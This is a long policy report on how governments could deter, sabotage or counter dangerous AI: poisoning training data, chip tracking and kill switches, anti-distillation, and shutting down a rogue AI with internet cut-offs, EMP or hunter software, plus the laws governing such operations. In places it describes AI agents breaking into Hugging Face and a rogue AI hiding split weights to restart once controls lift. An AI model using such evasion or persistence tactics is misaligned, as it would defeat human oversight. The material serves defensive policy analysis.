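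The state must also be able to strike the project. That looks feasible for now, because no one can defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Since a well-protected project would upset the balance, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

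Finally, the rival has to believe the threat. States would therefore explain their escalation steps beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people and be easier to threaten.

The strategy recommends protecting model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees but not against the most capable states, because security that strong would take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. The drawback is that a laboratory open to sabotage by a rival state is also open to theft by that state.

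### Would the threat work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence stable. A missile launch is unmistakable, the victim can tell where it came from, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back. An AI project advances in small steps, possibly out of sight, and an attack on it may fail. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered these and other critics in September 2025.

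The reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), convincingly answers one part of this comparison. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge for an attack, so the victim must know whom to punish and have weapons left. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. That doesn't require a surviving arsenal, and a developer may fear sabotage without knowing which rival would carry it out.

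#### Seeing the project

The reply is weaker on visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor information about rivals makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, which is true but doesn't help a government choose a target. They also point out that leading projects need enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat. Satellites can find such a building, but their images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to train a dangerous model. Developers may also learn to spread training across many smaller sites. In comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM suggested that states which value the balance might agree to keep their computing power concentrated, though this would require a good deal of trust between them.

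#### Deciding when to act

Wildeford and Delaney ask which step towards superintelligence would justify an attack, since a developer could take many small ones without crossing an obvious line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the trigger be a large fleet of AI systems beginning to design the next generation of AI entirely by itself. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that estimates of months to years are more common.

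That gives governments a better line than "human-level AI", which has no agreed definition. But a company can hand its research over to AI one task at a time, and a spy would struggle to identify when the work stopped depending on people. So the reply shows that a line can exist, though outsiders may not be able to tell when a company has crossed it.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. But a cyberattack on a large American AI project might also cross that limit, which would discourage China from carrying out the attack that MAIM depends on.

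#### Rebuilding, and the risk of war

A sabotaged developer can rebuild its data centre or train somewhere else. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state threatened with sabotage loses its project whether it gives in or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to keep the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a determined state, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This defends a weaker claim than the original one. Sabotage would only delay a determined state, roughly as it did at Natanz, and the remaining pressure would have to come from the willingness to escalate further.

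Attacking another country's AI projects risks war. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that Chinese leaders would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the AI race would cause tensions anyway and that clear warnings would reduce misunderstandings. Such warnings probably would help, but nobody has shown that they would help enough to outweigh the risk of bombing or hacking another nuclear power's most valuable companies.

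Secret sabotage also fits badly with the theory of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable enough to hide an attack. If the attack stays hidden, the developers see only a disappointing model and try again, having learned nothing about their rival's resolve. Secret sabotage may delay a project, but a government that wants to deter has to let the victim know about the attack.

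### Poisoning what a model learns

Data poisoning, which corrupts a model through its training data, appeals to saboteurs because developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, where anyone can publish.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that poisoning a large model took about as many documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in documents that taught each model to produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the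 smallest.

The poisoning took only a few hundred documents, but it made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is far from a general loss of ability. The models were also tiny compared with those a government would worry about. The result doesn't show that so few documents could make a leading model worse at research or warfare.

Poisoned training data can also be hard to detect. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., 2026) examines fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model, in small models. Some poisoned data had little effect by itself but created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, when mixed with clean and contrasting data. A developer who tests a suspicious batch separately might therefore find nothing wrong. But a saboteur outside the project rarely knows what else is in the training data,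 and so can't predict what the poisoned data will do.

#### Why one model is hard to single out

A government that poisons public web pages can't choose who collects them. American, European and Chinese developers gather much of the same text, and copies stay in archives for years. Companies in the government's own country might train on the poisoned text before the target does. The government could quietly warn them, but each warning would make a leak more likely.

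An insider at the rival company could place the poisoned material more precisely. The damage might still spread beyond that company, because Chinese developers publish many of their best models. In July 2026 Hugging Face used one of them, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. If an American agency had poisoned that model during training, Hugging Face, an American company, could have been relying on a sabotaged model in an emergency. Other developers also train new models on the answers of existing ones, which might pass on some of the damage.

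A more basic objection is that corrupted training could produce a capable model that behaves unpredictably, rather than a weak one, especially if the corruption interferes with the training meant to make the model safe. A government that attacked a project because it feared a loss of control could make that outcome more likely.

### Chips that report where they are or stop working

Chips are easier to target than data because each one can be identified and has an expected location. In 2026 the practical debate has mostly been about smuggling. In February a senior American official said the US government believed DeepSeek had trained its newest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Blackwells were then Nvidia's fastest chips and were barred from sale to China.

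#### Checking a chip's location

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The time the answer takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds has come from at most 1,000 kilometres away:

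distance ≤ 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Dividing by two accounts for the trip there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can only delay an answer, which makes the chip appear farther away than it is. To make it appear nearer, someone would have to extract its secret key and answer from elsewhere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, using several servers can narrow the location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country.

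If a chip stops responding, the government learns only that something may be wrong. Smugglers may have disconnected it, or its owner may have a network fault.

#### Switching a chip off

A location check alone doesn't prevent a chip from being used. The chip would need to refuse to work without permission, as the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version that requires a chip to regularly obtain a signed approval from a trusted authority. If the chip has moved to a forbidden country or detects tampering, it doesn't receive the approval and shuts down or works at reduced capacity. They believe that updates to the chips' built-in software could add much of this without a new physical design, though they accept that it wouldn't be perfectly secure.

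If each approval lasts 30 days, a stolen chip may run for most of a month before it stops, but if approvals last only an hour, a broken internet link could shut down a hospital's computers.

#### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, deals only with location. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would have accepted signal checks, on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept control of their chips. An August amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would require chips to have a location mechanism before export, starting one year after the law's enactment.

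At the start of December 2026, the act was close to passing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users.

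The act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Under that bill, advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

#### Nvidia's objections

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting them into China, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reports. In March 2026 an industry association to which Nvidia belongs called the tracking requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but they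 put nothing in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

Nvidia's own product makes it hard to argue that such checks are unworkable. Its Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and on 30 November the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. But customers install the software themselves, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, published while the company was developing it. Smugglers presumably won't install it, so a check that works against them has to be part of the chip or a condition of using it.

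Nvidia's security objection is stronger, and it applies mainly to remote disabling. The company's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a permanent flaw to exploit. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key, or stopped the authority from issuing approvals, might be able to shut down data centres in many countries at once. A location check carries less risk because a false reading doesn't turn anything off by itself.

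#### China's objections

China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors that give Americans access to secure systems. Nvidia denies it. Security specialists told TRT World that a location check doesn't have to expose a customer's data, so the complaint seems exaggerated for the features Nvidia has described. The complaint would be much fairer if made about Foster's licensing plan, because the United States could disable a chip that needs American permission to run by withholding that permission.

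Chinese buyers could respond by using Chinese chips where possible. American allies might become wary too, since an order from Washington already cut off their access to two Anthropic models overnight in June 2026. Features that disable chips also wouldn't work on older chips that can't receive them. They are therefore better suited to use against smuggled hardware and criminal data centres than against a rival state's main project, which would probably stop depending on such chips before anyone could disable them.

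### Spoiling a copied model

A rival can also build on an American model without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the American model's answers. This technique, called distillation, is common and often legitimate. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, distilled its models through fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. Just Security puts the total at more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts, with MiniMax responsible for about 13 million of the exchanges.

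Bans alone didn't work, partly because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also generate. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

A company can answer queries but make its answers less useful for training. It might hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially valuable to anyone trying to copy the model, and show only a short summary. It could also change the wording, or choose among equally good answers, in ways that readers barely notice but that distort what another model learns from the answers. Anthropic is developing countermeasures of this general kind. They have a clear advantage over poisoned web pages because only the company's own users receive the altered answers.

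It is much less clear how well these countermeasures work. Outsiders have trouble measuring how much a model gained from distillation, so they would also struggle to measure how much a countermeasure reduced that gain. A copier can test its new model and discard the answers that made it worse, or collect answers from another company. If the copier publishes a damaged model, the damage reaches everyone who downloads it.

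Planting errors in a model's answers would be a bad idea, because a company that can't reliably distinguish a copier from a programmer would eventually give false answers to an innocent customer, perhaps one writing software for a hospital. Withholding detail does less harm when the company guesses wrong, but it still makes the product worse for people who want to check the model's reasoning. A government could help most by telling AI companies which resellers are running the fraudulent accounts, since no company can see the accounts its competitors have closed.

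## Measures against an AI that has spread across the world

If a rogue AI copied itself onto computers in many countries, governments would have no single company to give orders to or building to raid. Nobody has publicly reported such a case, but in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* reports several objections, including one from Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who blames the July attack on Hugging Face on lax security around the test machines. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, John Thickstun of Cornell University points out that such a swarm would need enormous computing power and that advanced chips are scarce.

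*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, gives the fullest public account of how a government could counter an AI that has spread across the world. Vermeer assumes that the AI has already spread, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He examines three measures that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect: setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing software that attacks the AI. He sets out what would have to be true for each measure to work.

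### A nuclear pulse

When a nuclear weapon explodes at high altitude, its radiation knocks electrons loose from air molecules, and the moving electrons give off a powerful electromagnetic pulse. The fastest part of the pulse does most of the damage to electronics. It creates an electric field of up to about 50,000 volts per metre at the ground, so one centimetre of wire can pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more, so equipment on long cables is the most vulnerable. A slower part of the pulse can wreck the power grid.

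Walls weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to about a tenth, so the same centimetre of wire would pick up roughly 50 volts. Masonry and concrete block less of it, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity, which helps against the pulse. Vermeer thinks the construction of large data centres, the most likely targets, may shield them especially well. The only way to find out how many of their machines would survive is to set off a real pulse.

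A bigger bomb doesn't help much, because the field levels off at around 50,000 volts per metre. To get close to that strength on the ground, the weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse may then reach more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, an area the size of South Korea. Vermeer works out how many weapons it would take to hit a tenth of the world's land that hard:

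150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations

The mainland United States alone would need 50 to 100 explosions. They would have to be spaced out because the air needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes. The figure of a tenth is only an illustration, and far fewer weapons might be enough if the AI ran entirely in known data centres. But Vermeer points out that in that case officials would do better to cut off the data centres' power.

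To the other nuclear powers, American warheads exploding overhead would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might fire back without waiting for an explanation. A government could plead necessity under international law, but that would not stop a retaliatory strike already under way. Telling the other powers beforehand would reduce the danger, though an AI that had infiltrated their communications might also learn of the plan.

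Vermeer concludes that the pulse "may not be a viable technical option", which seems too mild. The pulse would probably do severe damage to the power grid, which people need to survive and to fight back, while its effect on the AI's own machines is uncertain. The AI might recover before hospitals do if it has backups in shielded buildings.

### Three ways to close the internet

The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from making new copies of itself and to keep the existing copies from working together. The shutdown would leave every existing copy in place.

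One measure is to interfere with internet routing. The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, each of which announces to its neighbours the blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. When a network withdraws these announcements, the others stop sending it traffic. If the companies that own the long-distance backbone all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable.

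The US government would need control of almost all these companies at once. Nobody publishes a list of them, and most of them are probably headquartered abroad. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also find new routes through smaller networks.

BGPSec, a newer security system, may offer a shortcut. It uses certificates to prove that route announcements are genuine, and these certificates depend on just five regional registries. If someone revoked the backbone companies' certificates, other networks would reject those companies' routes. But this would affect only networks that use BGPSec, and in an unrepresentative 2022 survey of operators, only 15% had even reviewed or tested it.

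Vermeer thinks domain names may be an easier target. When someone types in a web address, the domain name system looks up the numerical address of the right computer. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are American, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government might persuade them all to cooperate. However, the 13 servers exist as nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other machines store earlier answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. An AI could save the numerical addresses it needs and stay online, but few people could do the same, so the public would lose the internet before the AI did.

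The last option is to disconnect the cables. Networks connect to each other in more than 1,000 buildings called internet exchange points, and more than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. But traffic is unevenly spread, and Vermeer estimates that closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most of it. Those exchanges include sites in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and São Paulo, where the American president's wartime powers over communications don't apply. Even after such a shutdown, satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would remain.

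Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, replies that even a partial shutdown can disrupt an AI, although he expects some spread to continue. Such disruption is especially plausible for large models, which take longer to copy. Slowing a connection from 100 megabits per second to one would increase the time needed to copy a 140-gigabyte model from about three hours to about 13 days. Slow connections would do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating, because their messages can be very short.

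Either version would do very serious harm. Banks, traffic control, emergency services and the control systems of power and water companies all use the internet, and the people trying to delete the AI would have to coordinate without the internet. Gruetzemacher warns that an outage lasting days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend heavily on digital systems.

### Software that fights a rogue AI

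Vermeer gives counter-AI software somewhat better odds than the pulse or the shutdown, though nobody has built it. He describes two designs.

Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist came up with the idea behind "digital vermin". These programs would break into computers, copy themselves and use up processing time on useless calculations, leaving less for the AI. They would need to rewrite themselves to survive on new kinds of machine and to resist deletion. Ideally they would also contain an off switch for use after the crisis, but the AI might find it and use it first. Vermeer therefore treats the switch as optional, although without it the government could not control the programs it had released.

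A hunter program would be more selective. It would break into the machines running the rogue AI and delete it. To beat an opponent that adapts, it would need much freedom to choose its own methods, but people would also have to keep control of it. Vermeer suspects it may be impossible to have both. For instance, if a hunter must wait for human approval before each deletion, the rogue AI can use the time to move.

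The hunter would have a large advantage because a government could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to take computing power from scattered devices and get past their defences. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, provided that more computing power makes it more capable.

#### Reaper and Welchia

Programs that spread in order to remove other programs are almost as old as computer networks. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that copied itself and then wrote Reaper to find and delete the copies.

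Tomlinson recalled in OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* that Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines. The machines' operators were collaborators who had agreed to install the software that carried programs between computers, so neither Creeper nor Reaper had to break in. It was still hard to tell when Reaper had finished its job. The solution was to keep a list of the machines it had visited, which was easy with only 28. Asked whether a modern Reaper could clean up today's viruses, Tomlinson said he had thought about it for 45 seconds and called it impractical.

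In August 2003, somebody released a worm (a program that spreads by itself) on the open internet to remove another worm. Blaster had been infecting computers through a flaw in Windows for about a week when the new worm, Welchia, began using the same flaw to get in and remove it. Welchia also entered through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software (Naraine, 2003, *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*). Once inside, it downloaded and installed Microsoft's repair for the Windows flaw. When too many computers on one network did this at once, the traffic could bring the whole network down, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*.

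The US Navy suffered more from Welchia than from Blaster. Its antivirus software had kept Blaster out, and staff had tested Microsoft's patch and were about to install it. Then Welchia got in and nearly halted web services on 50,000 computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). After reading that three-quarters of the Navy's network was unusable, the Berkeley researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003) told a security mailing list that this should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

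The following month, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down for more than nine hours over two days, and American consulates worldwide could not issue visas during the outage. OODA Loop (2003) attributed the outage to Welchia. ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) is slightly more cautious about the cause, noting that officials did not publicly name the program but that a message to embassies reported Welchia at one facility.

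Welchia caused this disruption even though it was installing the correct patch for a real flaw. A hunter AI's job would be harder because it would have to decide which programs to delete from strangers' computers. If the rogue AI were based on a popular open-weight model, many of those computers might be running the same model legitimately.

The FBI avoided some of these dangers with Qakbot because the file it sent out did not spread by itself, and the bureau could have stopped distributing it if something went wrong. Governments could ask software companies to do something similar through automatic updates, which owners have already agreed to receive. Updates also carry risks. In 2024, one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, according to Gulf News. But a company can try an update on a few machines first and withdraw it if they fail, which nobody could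 do with Welchia.

### Copies that wait

Even if a shutdown stopped the AI from spreading, Gruetzemacher warns that the AI might start again as soon as the government restored the network. In his example, the AI has split its weights among many people's home devices and left behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that the emergency measures are ending, the program puts the weights back together and restarts the AI. The AI would probably run very slowly across so many devices, but it would know what had defeated it the first time.

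Gruetzemacher would keep the emergency measures in place until investigators had removed the AI. The surest method would be to replace the computers and network equipment, though he doubts any government would do this unless the AI had already caused a near-existential disaster. If the equipment is not replaced, machines should restart in a limited "safe mode" and stay in it until someone has checked them.

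Gruetzemacher also disagrees with Vermeer about when to use hunter software. Vermeer suggests releasing it first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would first cut the AI off from computing power and networks, because a hunter can't do that quickly, and then use hunters to clean up. His order makes more sense in an emergency, but a hunter that travels over the internet can't reach a disconnected machine. Technicians would have to bring it to each site, or reconnect small parts of the network one at a time and clean them as they went.

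### Cutting the power to one data centre

Vermeer left out measures that act on one place, such as cutting a data centre's power or disconnecting its network, because he was looking for worldwide effects. He also left out missile strikes and high-powered microwave weapons, which would be hard to use on that scale. He doesn't dismiss the local measures, and they may matter more in practice, because an AI has to start somewhere before it can spread across the world. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when the AI is capable but still depends on machines that people can identify. Switching those machines off would do far less harm than anything a government could try later.

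Cutting the power to a malicious AI would be difficult. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They might also not know which building the AI was in. Disconnecting the building from the grid might have no effect for some time, because on-site backup power could keep it running, as it did for data centres in two recent events when their grid connections failed.

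Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The obvious remedy is to give the order to the data centre's operator rather than the electricity company, since the operator can turn off the computers and the backup power together. This requires a reliable contact at each site and staff who have practised the shutdown, but no new technology.

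### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025 RAND began testing how American officials might handle a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, each with a different group playing the president's senior national security advisers. Current or former government officials filled about a third of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

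Each two-hour run had two rounds. In the first, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second round was set a week later. By then the government had learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, and the agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

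The participants spent much of the first round on who was responsible for the attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deploy forces quickly to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within a very short time to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

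The participants also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted to switch off only the systems most at risk, but did not know which those were or whether the government could organise a selective shutdown.

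In the second round, every group wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing to already be in place for a crisis like this. Participants in two groups discussed what the public should do. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

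The exercise is useful evidence of what people in these jobs would ask for, but it can't show whether any of those things would work, because RAND wrote the AI's actions in advance. A later attack supports the concern about attribution. Until OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, an American official could reasonably have suspected a foreign government.

### Agreeing on the alarm in advance

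A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), examines what should happen before such a crisis. The report found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Early warning relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in normal use. The report recommended a shared definition of loss of control, regular drills at AI companies, and protection for employees who report problems. It also recommended that governments track large concentrations of computing power and consider requiring companies to report serious incidents.

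OpenAI's new alarm procedure partly achieves this, but it covers only one company. The AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports if Congress passed it.

European officials ran into the same gaps in 2026. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. Their own government had funded the developer in the scenario, which made acting against it politically difficult. In the second round an equally capable open-weight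 model appeared, and the officials lost even the influence they had over FlowGPT's developer.

Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should use a measure only when the harm from the AI is roughly as great as the harm the measure would cause. Officials would struggle to estimate either one during an attack, so they would need to study the likely effects of a network or power cut beforehand. This rule also gives governments a reason to stockpile food and medicine and to strengthen the power grid. If people can get through a week without the internet, leaders can justify ordering a shutdown earlier, while the AI has fewer copies.

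Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cut-offs for accidents that develop too fast for people to meet and decide what to do, such as many AI systems triggering one another. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. An AI company could install something similar now, designed so that the AI system disconnects if the cut-off fails. Gruetzemacher would rarely use automatic cut-offs for power grids or other national-scale infrastructure, where one false alarm could kill people.

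## The law on disrupting AI systems abroad

An AI company can install a cut-off in its own data centre, and police with a warrant can clean computers in their own country. When the machines are abroad, a government's own law must authorise someone to act, and international law must permit or at least excuse the operation. The international requirement is harder to meet because many of the rules depend on which state is responsible for an attack, and an AI agent may not be acting for any state.

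### Soldiers and spies in the United States

American law has separate rules for the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, although both may do the same thing to the same computer. The armed forces rely mainly on section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. With proper authorisation, it lets the defence secretary conduct cyber operations to defend the United States and its allies, secretly if necessary and in places where there is no fighting. Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence organisation, carries them out.

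The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* governs covert action by intelligence agencies, which means attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must first sign a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours of the decision. A finding can't authorise a breach of the Constitution or an American statute, but the provision doesn't mention international law.

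The covert-action rules exempt "traditional" military activities, and in 2018 Congress declared that secret military operations in cyberspace belong in that category. Cyber Command could therefore probably corrupt a Chinese training run in secret without a presidential finding, as part of a military plan that the president or the defence secretary had approved. The president would need to sign a finding for the CIA to do the same thing.

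The congressional intelligence committees normally hear about a covert action beforehand, while the armed services committees generally hear about a secret military operation after it has begun, as DeVine (2022) explains in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. Watford (2023), in *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, calls the division between military and intelligence work outdated because the two are so hard to tell apart in cyberspace.

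The U.S. military must report a "sensitive" cyber operation to Congress within 48 hours, but this rule may not cover an operation against an AI that nobody controls. The U.S. Code defines a sensitive operation as one against a foreign country, its proxy forces or a foreign terrorist organisation, and a runaway agent on a rented server is arguably none of these. Congress would still hear about the operation in a quarterly briefing, or within 48 hours if the military had used a tool approved as a weapon.

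Presidents also set their own approval rules. Barack Obama's 2012 directive reportedly required several departments to agree on significant operations. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced it with a classified memorandum, NSPM-13. The memorandum reportedly gives the head of Cyber Command more authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The military then adopted a policy of "defending forward", or disrupting attackers at the source, including on foreign networks. Around the 2018 congressional elections, for example, Cyber Command cut off internet access at a Russian company that ran fake American social media accounts.

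Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov (2026). That total includes defensive work, so it is a poor measure of how often the command disrupts anyone. Officials want to do more disruption. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's senior cyber policy official, told a House committee in April that a purely defensive posture was "no longer sufficient".

Congress added special powers in 2018 against sustained campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, and in 2022 against campaigns by any foreign power that target the government or critical infrastructure. Neither provision covers an AI agent of unknown origin. Section 394 mentions foreign powers only as one example of a threat, so Cyber Command could probably rely on its general wording to act against such an agent.

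The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, a presidential memorandum of August 2026, opened another route by letting vetted companies carry out operations against foreign criminal groups under government control. The officials who run the programme can't approve any operation likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force under international law. They must assume that a group doesn't belong to a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows that it does. That assumption determines whether the programme may act, but it would be no defence if the group turned out to be a state's own hackers and their government complained. The memorandum covers only groups of offenders, so it gives no obvious authority to act against an AI that nobody is directing.

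### Britain's joint force

Britain's National Cyber Force, founded in 2020, combines staff from the Ministry of Defence, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the government's defence laboratory. Ministers approve its operations. For example, section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a minister authorise intelligence officers to do things abroad that would otherwise make them liable in British courts.

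This avoids the American argument over labels, but Parliament is told less than Congress. Its Intelligence and Security Committee reviews the force's work, and ministers have no duty to report each operation within 48 hours. The force's preferred method may also work poorly against AI. A 2023 account by the force emphasised making opponents lose confidence in their technology and information, which would not discourage anyone if an agent had no human operator.

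### When an operation breaks international law

International lawyers work mainly from two documents, neither of which is a treaty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies existing law to cyberspace. Independent experts wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. The *Articles on State Responsibility*, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, cover when a state has broken the law and what may excuse the breach. Courts treat many of these articles as binding custom. Dozens of governments have also published their own views on how the law applies to cyberspace.

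None of this law was written with AI agents in mind. At a workshop in November 2025, some scholars argued that AI changes only the speed and scale of cyber operations, while others thought the technology was developing too unpredictably to be sure of that. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) concludes that the existing rules still apply. But the workshop focused on war, in which a government usually knows whom it is fighting.

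#### Consent

An operation is lawful if the state where the machines are located consents to it and the operation stays within the limits of that consent. US Cyber Command's "hunt forward" teams, which look for intruders on foreign networks at the host government's invitation, work on this basis. A hosting company's permission is not enough. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, lets police read certain data abroad with the permission of a person entitled to disclose it, but it doesn't let them delete anything.

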